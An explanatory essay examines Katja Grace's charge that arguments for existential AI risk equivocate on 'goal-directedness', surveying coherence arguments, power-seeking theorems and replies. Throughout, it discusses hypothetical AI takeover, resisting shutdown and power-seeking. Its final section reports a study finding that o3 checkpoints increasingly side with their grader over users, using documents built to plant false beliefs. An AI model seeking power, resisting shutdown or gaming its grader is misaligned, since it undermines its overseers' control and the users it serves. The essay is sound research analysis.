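# Does "goal-directedness" mean one thing in arguments for AI risk?

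## Katja Grace's argument that the word covers several concepts

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future away from people. One of the most common arguments for taking this possibility seriously is that AI systems more capable than any human will have goals, that people would find a world that satisfied those goals terrible, and that the systems will be capable enough to bring that world about. The first premise is about "goal-directedness". Roughly, a system is goal-directed if its behaviour pushes the world toward some outcomes and away from others. For example, a chess program pushes toward checkmate, while a pocket calculator just returns an answer.

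In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" is short for existential risk), Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues that a rough sense of "goal-directedness" is not good enough. She suspects that the word changes its meaning partway through the argument. The goal-directedness that people have reason to expect in future AI systems may not be the kind that would make those systems deadly.

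### The basic case for risk

Grace pieced the standard case together from conversations in the AI risk community and from reading. By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The case has three steps:

1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes that goal-directed superhuman systems want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
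3. Such systems will be able to take control of the future from humans, so the future will very likely be bad.

Grace lists three forces that might make superhuman systems goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is valuable, for instance economically, so people will want to build systems that show it. Machine-learning training may produce goal-directed systems even when nobody intends it. Finally, according to coherence arguments, a system with inconsistent preferences has reason to make them consistent, so mildly goal-directed systems may become more strongly goal-directed over time.

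Several points support the claim that the goals will be bad. Nobody has a usable way to point a machine at human goals, and nobody knows a procedure that gives a powerful system whatever goal its makers choose. It is also easy to find goals that serve a system's owner for a while and then end in catastrophe. For example, a system whose sole objective is to maximize a company's revenue might do the company a lot of good before it had the influence to pursue revenue at everyone else's expense. Grace's objection addresses the last point, that most goals give a system reason to want control of everything.

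People still make the case in much this form. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligent AI is very likely to show goal-oriented behaviour, that it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that building it with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

### Why a utility maximizer would want everything

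One kind of goal-directedness has an exact definition. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and the numbers say how much each outcome is wanted. A utility maximizer always does what has the highest expected value under one such function, given its beliefs. For each action *a* open to it, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome if it does *a*, and adds up the results:

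EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Then it takes the action with the largest total. The word "always" means that the sum includes every opportunity, however strange or far from the original task.

Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Making everything a red cube would satisfy both, but painting and reshaping take energy, and either project might fail for lack of it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are a thousand objects, none of them red or cubic yet, and enough energy for a thousand operations, each of which paints or reshapes one object. Satisfying both people would take two thousand operations. Each object painted therefore means one fewer cube, so each person has reason to take all the energy, even though neither objects to what the other wants.

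The example illustrates instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and power. Grace notes exceptions for utility functions that are easy to satisfy completely or that concern only the near future. For example, someone who cares mostly about winning their current timed chess game should not use up their time acquiring resources that would help them play better chess. Still, a large class of goals becomes dangerous when a utility maximizer pursues them, which is what the second step of the basic case requires.

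The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of instrumental convergence in 2012. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds an unstated inference in it, from the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals to the claim that many intelligent agents will pursue those means, which is harder to establish. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, he remarks, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. He observes that arguments from usefulness to pursuit often assume agents who optimize in something like the expected-utility sense, which is close to Grace's worry. He then sets that point aside and argues instead that agents care about several things at once. But a utility maximizer could also care about several things, with a utility function that gives weight to each, so the bank example bears mainly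 on whether an AI system's goals would be bad. Grace's doubt is more basic, since she questions whether the system is the sort of thing that pursues any goal to the end.

### Thermostats, pseudo-agents and a tidy house

Grace calls a machine a "pseudo-agent" if it pushes toward particular goals without being a utility maximizer. Utility maximization is computationally intractable, so every goal-directed thing that physically exists, including people, is at best a pseudo-agent.

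Grace pictures something like a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end. A little further along is a thermostat with a better algorithm for adjusting the heat, and then one that also controls the windows intelligently. Much further along might be a system that skillfully takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, including upgrading the house, buying research and development, influencing the culture around it and building a vast mining empire. Grace thinks humans might not be very far along this spectrum, but that they already resemble utility maximizers enough to be alarming.

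She also suspects that a single scale of agency is too simple. How consistently a system evaluates its options may be separate from how strongly it tends to modify itself toward greater consistency. Trading software, for example, could rank every possible trade by one formula and never change the formula. Calling a system "more agentic" for having more of either property obscures the difference.

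If every real system is a pseudo-agent, we can't infer anything about risk from the fact that pseudo-agents exist. Grace's objection depends on a narrower class, which she calls weak pseudo-agents. These systems make some objective much more likely to be achieved while acting even less like utility maximizers than humans do.

Grace's example is a robot controlled entirely by a huge set of IF-THEN rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north" and "if the hands are by the legs and the body is in the kitchen, raise the hands to the waist." Together the rules form a kind of vector field: for each state the robot can be in, they give a direction in which each of its parts should move. With the right rules, the robot runs around and reliably leaves the house tidy, and anyone watching would say it was trying to tidy up.

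But no process in the robot optimizes for tidiness, so Grace argues that it will not find new and strange ways to get a tidy house, and will not reliably seek one in novel circumstances. If someone moves the laundry basket to the attic, the robot may keep dropping socks where the basket used to be. It is also under no pressure to become a more coherent agent, unless its rules happen to include reflexes that move its thoughts in that direction. Grace expects that someone could build a system like this to keep house or to run a person's social media presence.

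The robot shows that a machine can reliably produce an outcome without any drive to secure it by every available means. It is weaker evidence about superhuman systems. Somebody had to foresee the situations that the robot's rules cover, but much of what people would want from a superhuman AI, such as new science, involves situations nobody has foreseen. To do well in those, a system needs to find methods its makers did not supply, which the robot cannot do. Perhaps a system could have that ability within its work and still show no zeal about the rest of the world, but the example of a robot made of reflexes can't settle that question.

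### The charge of equivocation

An argument equivocates when it uses one word in two senses and its conclusion depends on our not noticing. With the two senses written out, the join in the basic case looks like this:

1. Economic value, training and coherence pressure will make superhuman AI systems goal-directed, in the sense that they reliably push toward certain outcomes.
2. Goal-directed systems, in the sense of utility maximizers, have reason to control everything that bears on their goals, which makes most possible goals very bad.
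3. So superhuman AI systems will probably have very bad goals.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the systems in premise 1 may not be among the utility maximizers in premise 2. To be valid, the argument needs a further premise that whatever reliably pushes toward an outcome either is already a utility maximizer or tends to become one.

Grace rejects the claim that weaker goal-directedness is the same thing as utility maximization, because a system can tend to bring about an outcome in a range of circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to pursue it. The claim has some intuitive appeal, since a system inclined toward an outcome in any plausible sense would seem to have an interest in anything that might help bring it about. But consistent adherence to one evaluation of everything is part of the definition of utility maximization, "not a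 law of physical systems". The household robot is enough to refute the claim. Weaker goal-directedness might still lead to utility maximization, but that is a claim about what happens to real systems over time, and a definition can't establish it.

The objection applies more strongly to some of the three forces than to others. Grace agrees that coherence arguments point toward utility maximization in particular, though she doubts that a muddled system repairing itself would reliably become a utility maximizer. It is less clear what economic value favours, since a buyer mainly needs a system that can achieve a given objective. Grace says she does not know what kind of entity training most naturally produces.

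A later version of the case, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, reduces the ambiguity but leaves a gap in the argument. In this 2024 wiki page, Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart claim only that "at least some" superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed, meaning that they systematically choose actions that make some states of the world more probable than others. They intend this to be weaker than having a consistent utility function, so that it covers humans, whose choices between gambles can be inconsistent but who still bring about certain outcomes on net. The weak definition makes the first premise easier to believe but the second harder to establish, because the danger must now follow from that weak property alone. The page lists Grace's earlier objection among its open questions, with a horse as the example. A horse is weakly agentic and useful,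 and plausibly worth much more to its owner than one that zealously optimized for something. AI Impacts' *Will advanced AI be agentic?*, the companion page where a defence of the first premise would go, was still a stub at its last edit in September 2024.

### A similar charge about "intelligence"

A year before Grace's post, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argued that the case for AI risk equivocates on a different word, "intelligence". The case, as they reconstruct it, has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but on different readings of "intelligence". In their view, an AI would need general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, to escape human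 control. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

Müller and Cannon argue that neither reading works for both premises. A generally intelligent system could reflect on a monstrous goal and revise it, as people sometimes do. A purely instrumental Go program that never looks beyond the board threatens nobody. If the program does look beyond the board and realizes that being turned off would stop it from winning, they see no principled reason why it couldn't also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go.

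Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence suffices throughout the argument for AI risk. A superintelligent machine with the goal of maximizing paperclips could reflect on that goal, but it would need a criterion for comparing alternatives, and its criterion is how many paperclips each would produce. Switching to ecosystem preservation would usually not produce more, so the machine would keep its goal except in odd cases such as blackmail by a stronger AI. Häggström allows one other possible exception, though he is sceptical of it. Objective moral truths might exist, and any sufficiently intelligent agent might both learn them and feel compelled to act on them.

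Häggström's defence is a strong answer to Müller and Cannon, but it doesn't help against Grace's argument. The paperclip machine keeps its goal because it already ranks every option by one fixed measure, so Häggström has assumed a utility maximizer from the start. He admits that his defence is somewhat circular, since it presupposes that such stable final goals are possible, and he thinks it is debatable whether humans have final goals at all.

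### How much goal-directedness is enough

Grace has a further objection that would apply even if goal-directedness turned out to be a single scale, with a rock at the bottom and a utility maximizer at the top. The forces behind goal-directedness are presumably of finite strength, so the danger depends on how fast coherence pressure would change a given system and how far up the scale disaster begins. These are empirical questions, and the basic case leaves both open. If the pressure needed ten thousand years to turn a household robot into a utility maximizer, it would be real but no cause for alarm. If the scale has several dimensions, as Grace suspects, there may be no single threshold.

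The missing threshold is a problem for both Grace's objection and the case for risk. Grace finds humans alarmingly like utility maximizers, though humans are inconsistent pseudo-agents. If a system no more coherent than a person but far more capable could do catastrophic harm, the case for risk would not need utility maximization, and the equivocation would matter much less. Thorstad argues that showing AI systems would seek some power is not enough, because the conclusion requires that they seek it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

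Grace presents these points as gaps in the argument, not as a refutation. She allows that a gap may be fillable, and that someone may already have filled it in work she has not read. She might even think a gap can probably be filled, even if she does not know how. In 2022 she concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she did not see how one would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

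*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to fill the gap. Its author grants that pseudo-agents are possible but expects them only as a first generation. In the author's view, the superintelligent systems to fear are those that became superintelligent by rewriting themselves, many times and very quickly, until they saw nothing left to correct, and those would be utility maximizers. If pseudo-agents instead build newer pseudo-agents within a large economy, the author writes, trust and reliability may shape the results more than coherence does, and may push toward less agency.

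## Whether coherence arguments lead from weak goals to utility maximization

Coherence arguments are the most direct attempt to supply the premise missing from the basic case. They are meant to show that an agent whose preferences cannot be represented by a single utility function will sometimes lose something it values and get nothing in return, which would give it a reason to change those preferences.

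### A money pump made of fruit

Philosophers usually show the loss with money-pump arguments. In these arguments, an otherwise rational agent that breaks a supposed rule of rationality would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face (Gustafsson 2022, *Money-Pump Arguments*).

Grace describes an agent with circular preferences among four fruits. It prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. Suppose it starts with an apple, will pay one cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers, and will swap fruits it likes equally for free.

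1. It swaps the apple for a pear and pays one cent.
2. It swaps the pear for an orange and pays one cent.
3. It swaps the orange for a banana for free.
4. It swaps the banana for an apple and pays one cent.

It now has an apple again and three cents less, and a dealer could take it round as often as its money lasted.

Grace then imagines the agent trying to repair itself. It notices that its preferences about oranges are inconsistent. It prefers oranges to pears when it compares them directly, but it also prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, and it values bananas and oranges equally, which implies that it prefers pears to oranges. The agent compromises by lowering the value of oranges to that of pears, but it now prefers bananas to oranges. On the next lap, swapping a pear for an orange is free, but swapping the orange for a banana costs a cent, so the lap still costs three cents.

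Reversing any one of the three strict preferences would have made the agent coherent. If it came to prefer apples to pears, for instance, it would consistently rank apples first and pears last. So the example shows only that a sensible-looking repair can leave an agent exactly as incoherent as before, not that self-repair is hopeless. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than successes, but she is unsure how well the fruit trader represents a real incoherent system.

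An incoherent agent may also never try to repair its preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page written mainly by Grace, gives four conditions for coherence pressure to change an agent from within. The agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency, the realistic chance of loss has to be large enough to merit its attention, the prospect of loss has to move it toward coherence, and it has to be able to alter its own preferences. The third condition might not hold. The fruit trader approved of every swap it made, so it could just as well conclude that paying three cents for nothing is a good deal.

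### Shah's objection that any behaviour maximizes something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that even perfect coherence would tell us very little about what a system does. Consider a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. For every history of the world so far, *h*, and every action *a*, define a utility function like this:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is what the robot would in fact do after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

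We chose U afterwards to fit the robot's twitching, so the robot scores the maximum at every moment and perfectly maximizes U. But it doesn't want to twitch as much as possible, a desire that might give it a reason to seize spare parts and electricity.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs the rest of the objection roughly as follows:

1. Any observable behaviour is consistent with maximizing expected utility.
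2. So the fact that a system maximizes expected utility implies nothing about how it will behave.
3. In particular, it does not imply that the system will be goal-directed in the intuitive sense, which excludes twitching on the floor.
4. Not all behaviour is dangerous, so a property that is compatible with all behaviour cannot imply danger.

The same reasoning can excuse the fruit trader. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they started with less money, but the airline has not used them as a money pump, because they wanted the trip. Perhaps the fruit trader wanted to hold a pear, an orange and a banana in turn.

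A natural response is that U explains the robot's behavior very badly. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximizer. A program that predicts the robot by printing "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the whole world and works out which twitch maximizes U. A chess program, by contrast, is much easier to predict by asking what move would help it win than by working through its code by hand. Shah replied that this definition includes too many systems, since many people without technical expertise predict their laptops best by treating them as if they had goals, and they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. His reply works against a definition that depends on how much the observer knows, but less well against one based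 on the shortest predictive program. The latter definition still needs an argument that powerful AI systems will meet it.

### Grace's reply about what goes on inside

In 2021 Grace accepted that a coherent system could in principle behave in any way, but denied that this makes coherence irrelevant. Coherence can matter by making some behaviours more probable, even if it rules none out. The example of the twitching robot shows only that coherence alone never reduces the probability of a behaviour to zero.

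She also argues that whether a system is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on ones an observer could invent for it. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could explain these choices by saying that the program enjoys talking to the gym's sales bot, or likes prices with a large sum of prime factors. But if it actually wants its user to have a gym membership, a better membership, and money, and weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

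Grace describes two parked cars, each with a couple inside, to show that inner conflict can be real without being visible in behaviour. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second is more likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

Grace guesses that a system reformed to be more coherent usually ends up with preferences close to its original ones, but less conflicted. A system that was indifferent to trading a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It would also waste less effort, as a company does when it stops cycling through chief executives with incompatible plans, and so would push harder toward its goals. She thinks few such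 changes would end in twitching, and concludes that pressure toward coherence is probably also pressure toward goal-directedness in the intuitive sense.

She does not claim that the pressure toward coherence is strong. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, although she notes that computers have quickly done other things that took biological and cultural evolution that long. The arguments do not obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences, such as the household robot made of reflexes in her later example. The people who build a system may also correct it, but they would do so to make it serve their own preferences. For example, an AI could consistently value a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days, and its owner might still want to fix it.

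### The narrower dispute over weak goals

In the discussion under Grace's 2021 essay, the researcher Richard Ngo replied that the main thing missing was an account of what it means for a real system to be a coherent utility maximizer, rather than a better argument about probabilities. If we infer preferences from behaviour, Shah's objection applies. If we look inside the system, we need to know which internal features count as preferences, and Ngo pointed out that Grace's tentative criterion, in a footnote, was whether they tend to produce actions that favour certain outcomes, which is again about behaviour.

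Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points reach zero. Health points are obviously related to health, and one could prove theorems about them. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go wrong, because the concept leaves out cells and metabolism. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a proof that doctors doing triage should reason with health points would still be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it could help with triage but doubted that it would help anyone understand a liver. He thought that people who reason about AI design in terms of utilities make the same mistake as the doctor designing the liver. The example of the parked cars gives Grace some support here, since it shows that hidden differences can matter, but a couple's quarrel is easy to recognize because we already know what people's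 preferences are like.

By the end of their exchange, Shah and Grace agreed more than the titles of their essays suggest. Shah said that the coherence argument makes sense if you assume that an agent cares about things and that those things are fairly simple. But he said that mathematics and logic alone don't show that a superintelligent system cares about things. Grace then distinguished weakly having goals (having some drive toward something at least sometimes) from strongly having goals (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Shah confirmed that he was disputing the step from intelligence to weak goals. They also agreed that the pressure from weak goals toward strong ones probably doesn't exist in systems with no goals, and that nobody knows how strong it is in other systems.

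The step from weak to strong goals is the one that matters most for Grace's later charge of equivocation. Neither of them claimed here that coherence arguments create more than a force of unknown strength toward strong goals.

### Thornley on incomplete preferences

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) disputes an earlier step in the argument. Thornley argues that no theorem proves what AI safety writers often claim, that an agent will be liable to pursue strategies worse than some available alternative unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The famous results, such as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as an expected utility maximizer, but not that an agent loses anything by violating the axioms. Money-pump arguments are supposed to show that, but they rest on substantive assumptions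 about how agents choose, and Thornley thinks one crucial assumption is probably false.

Thornley concentrates on the completeness axiom, which requires an agent, for any two options, to prefer one or to be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent prefers a fresh apple to a bruised one but has no preference between either of them and a coconut. This isn't indifference, because if the coconut were exactly as good as the fresh apple, it would have to be better than the bruised one. In the attempted money pump, the agent is offered a coconut for its fresh apple, and then a bruised apple for the coconut. Its preferences allow both swaps, which would leave it with a worse apple than it started with.

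Thornley answers that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. After it gives up the fresh apple for the coconut, it will refuse to trade the coconut for the bruised apple. This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, and those preferences can stay incomplete. If Thornley is right, an agent can avoid the loss without becoming a utility maximizer.

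One critic of *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong, since the theorems are real and concern a kind of coherence. The critic also challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't seem very dumb. The objection to the title is mostly about words. A more interesting reply is that the agent's policy may make its preferences look complete from the outside. Once it has given up the fresh apple for the coconut, it acts as if the coconut were better than the bruised apple, and a long enough series of choices might fill in many such gaps. But how they fill in depends on the order of the offers, so this doesn't show that the agent had one utility function all along.

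### Bales on whether avoiding exploitation is worth it

A system could be open to exploitation and have no good reason to remove the vulnerability. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the argument that AI at least as capable as humans will behave as if maximizing expected utility because it will be too competent to let anyone exploit it. He finds problems with every premise, though he suspects the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how an AI behaves.

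He thinks one axiom, continuity, lacks a money pump. If you prefer A to B and B to C, continuity requires you to give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of C is small enough. An agent that violated this by refusing any risk of C might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, a penny to remove a 0.01% risk, and so on without limit. Paying this way may be odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

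Bales also doubts that competition eliminates incoherence. Many company boards decide by majority vote, even though this can make their preferences cyclic, with one majority preferring X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. If boards have survived ruthless commercial competition despite this defect, either it rarely harms them much or voting has benefits that make up for it. A possible money pump does no harm unless somebody has the knowledge, motive and means to operate it. And anyone who wants to take advantage of an AI system can instead lie to it, threaten it or outtrade it, and coherent preferences don't protect against any of these.

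Coherence has drawbacks too. It takes a great deal of computation and uses effort that could go into, say, understanding financial markets. Bales also gives the example of an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is training a successor. To make the successor coherent, the AI has to drop or reverse one of these preferences. Suppose the successor prefers A to C. It will then give up resources to get A instead of C. Its maker prefers C, so from the maker's point of view this makes things worse. An incoherent system may therefore have reason, given its own preferences, not to correct its incoherence. This is a problem for the suggestion, in the LessWrong post on the cruxes of Grace's argument, that systems will rewrite themselves until nothing is left to correct. Bales notes that the example assumes an AI that cares about outcomes regardless of which system brings them about.

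He accepts the weaker claim that optimization will push advanced AI toward approximating agents that nobody can exploit, especially in situations it often meets and where exploitation is a serious risk. This pressure may make an AI trade consistently. It is less clear that it would make the AI consistent about strange opportunities far from its work, which are the ones that make utility maximization alarming.

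### From utility maximization to power

Even if some AI systems do become utility maximizers, it is a further question whether they would seek power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives a precise version of the claim that they would. He considers an expected utility maximizer whose goals we know nothing about, so that no outcome is more likely than any other to be the one it wants. He models power as the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) the agent can bring about.

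Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, such an agent is more likely to choose the position with the larger range. If the larger range extends the smaller in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. For example, a destroyed agent is left with the single lottery that results from doing nothing, while an agent that survives can usually still get that lottery by doing nothing and has others to choose from.

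In most real choices, however, each option opens some possibilities and closes others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. His proof uses a choice between two positions, with four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a chance of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the others does better in the first position, where it can rule out the one it hates. An agent that wants just one outcome does better in the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3, so which position is more powerful depends on the agent's goals.

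The difficulty shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every utility maximizer. Tarsney's results are therefore most worrying when an AI has a good chance of near-total control, and are of little use for predicting what an AI with many rivals would do in a world like the present one. He leaves open whether real AI systems will have goals that are anything like random, and when seeking power for oneself means taking it from others. His theorems also assume expected utility maximization. He calls this a substantive assumption and is sceptical of coherence arguments for it, so the theorems cannot fill the gap that Grace identified.

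Thorstad criticizes earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which show that most ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the states an agent can reach favour keeping options open. Since a system that is shut down stays in one state for ever, most assignments favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most assignments favour going there. Then either we could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, which is hard to believe, or a sensible agent would see that all these states are much alike, in which case counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour. This problem does not affect Tarsney's results for cases where one position includes every option of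 another, because those results do not depend on counting states.

Thorstad also argues that we can infer little about a particular agent from what most possible reward assignments favour. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, and if we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values favour some crime. This does not make him any more likely to commit one. The comparison with an AI assumes that it will have learned roughly decent values, as Thorstad did, but a premise of the basic case for risk is that nobody knows how to ensure this. Thorstad's evidence that an AI will learn such values is thin. It includes a conversation in which GPT-4o, by now an old model, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and a model may not act as it answers. But he is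 right that we can't tell how likely a system is to have a bad goal by counting the bad goals it could have, because the likelihood depends on how it was trained.

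## Which kind of goal-directedness demand and training favour

The other two forces in the basic case are economic demand and training, and Grace doubted that either clearly pointed toward utility maximization.

### What buyers would pay for

Grace argues that people will buy goal-directed systems because they automate high-level strategy. Suppose a shopkeeper wants more customers. A system without goals could do most of the thinking, such as drafting advertisements or estimating how many people a discount would attract, but somebody would still have to decide what needed doing and ask the system the right questions. A goal-directed system could take the objective, decide what to do and do it.

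A utility maximizer would do this job more thoroughly than a weak pseudo-agent, so buyers have some reason to want one. But Grace points out that the case for AI risk also gives them a reason to avoid one. If a utility maximizer produces terrible results whenever its goals differ slightly from its owner's, it should also cause many smaller problems. A shopkeeper who asked one for more customers without mentioning profit might go bankrupt. Buyers can rarely spell out everything they care about, so they should prefer a system that does much of what they want without side effects bad enough to cancel the benefit. Grace expects buyers to choose more agency than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people, but she sees no reason to expect a very high degree of it.

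As minor evidence, she notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who try to advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. Employers do have this preference, though companies also pay a great deal for founders and inventors. And a rule-following employee is only useful if they also follow the rules unsupervised, which depends on how they learned them.

### Jenner and Treutlein on hard objectives

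In October 2022 the AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied that one can make the case for risk without mentioning utility maximization. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved, whatever goes on inside it. People have objectives, so they will build systems like this. If a system only suggests plans and people carry them out, Jenner and Treutlein apply the definition to the system and the people together.

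Their argument uses this behavioural goal-directedness throughout, so it does not equivocate. The danger comes from the difficulty of the objective:

1. People will want AI systems to achieve harder and harder objectives, eventually including some that all of humanity cannot achieve at present.
2. A system that reliably achieves such an objective must find new and strange routes to it.
3. Most of those routes include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.
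4. Nobody knows how to build a system that achieves a sufficiently hard objective without harmful steps of this kind.

Jenner and Treutlein accept that a system could drive a car from A to B reliably without being dangerous. But some objectives, such as preventing all diseases, are very hard in themselves, and others become hard through competition. An AI that places political advertisements might be good enough to win an election and still be harmless. Once the other party has such an AI too, the objective becomes beating an opponent that has a powerful AI, which is harder.

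The second step is nearly true by definition, as they say. If nobody can achieve something by any known route, whoever achieves it has found a new one. This also means that Grace's household robot is no longer a reassuring example, since it was safe because it would never find a new way to get a tidy house. But a route can be new without being strange in the worrying sense. For example, the first proof of a theorem that mathematicians have tried to prove for a century is a new route, but it consists entirely of mathematical steps.

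The third step is less secure. It resembles the counting arguments that Thorstad criticized, because we can't infer which route a trained system will find from the fact that most possible routes include a certain kind of action. In support of the step, Jenner and Treutlein cite experience that training systems to achieve objectives routinely produces unintended side effects, which they expect to become more dangerous as objectives demand more capability. The step is most convincing for objectives like the election, which mostly require influencing people, and less so for the theorem, though a system might still seek more computers to prove it.

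They also answer the argument about buyers. They agree that people will probably not build systems they know will have terrible results, but describe two ways people might find out too late. The harm could be gradual and hard to see, so that the world slowly lost almost everything of value. Or safety techniques could work well up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly, with no chance to try again. This is a good partial reply, because buyers can only avoid harm they notice. They think trial and error will quite likely stop working before AI systems can take over safety research, but they regard this as an important open disagreement. They also admit that their view of how hard the crucial objectives are rests on "fuzzy intuitions".

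### Soares on long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Grace on Twitter that narrow systems that don't optimize "can exist but won't matter". An argument he published in 2023 helps explain why.

Soares observed that the AI of the time was bad at long projects, such as novel large-scale engineering, and also showed little behaviour that looked like wanting. He argued that these were more or less the same fact. A long project keeps running into surprises, and a system can finish it only by turning back toward its target after each one. Soares calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, and makes no claim about feelings or anything else inside the machine. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

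He adds that an AI's target may differ from the one its makers trained it on. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals and their friends' admiration, and then invented birth control. If a capable AI acquired its own target in this way, an attempt to switch it off would be another obstacle to get round.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected that this conflates two things. A language model asked to achieve X will propose ways around obstacles to X. If asked for Y instead, it may do the same for Y, without having either as its own goal. Another participant imagined an AI working toward a six-month objective while a person rated each hour of work by how much it seemed to help. The AI might finish the project even if it only ever aimed to produce an hour's work that the rater would like.

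Soares partly answers this in an earlier comment, where he argues that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a long plan in advance, so something has to keep reasoning as results come in. That seems right, but a new request at each stage could also keep the reasoning going. He makes a strong case that long tasks require persistence within the task, but he doesn't show that the system will still care about the outcome after the task ends, or that it will resist a person who changes the request.

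Christiano wrote that an AI system that gets high reward in a wide variety of settings is especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably comes with it. Researchers have since found a way to test for this.

### What training rewards

Grace guessed in 2022 that training produced something closer to her robot made of IF-THEN rules than to a utility maximizer, "at least at present". She added that present systems were not the concern. Developers have since relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often a program, such as one that checks whether code passes its tests.

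A model trained like this might learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, which is called reward-seeking. The two dispositions are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by giving models false beliefs. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then did ordinary programming tasks. If *R* is the share of solutions that use the style, the measure is

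gap = *R*(grader likes it, users don't) − *R*(users like it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither choice was better. Other runs replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

Each part of the design rules out another explanation. The documents described more than the grader's taste, because a helpful model might otherwise have inferred that users shared it. The researchers kept the information out of the prompt, where the model might have disbelieved it or recognized a test. The documents also never showed AI models adopting a style, since the model could have copied them. As a check, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each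 model had learned to please.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one capability-focused training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

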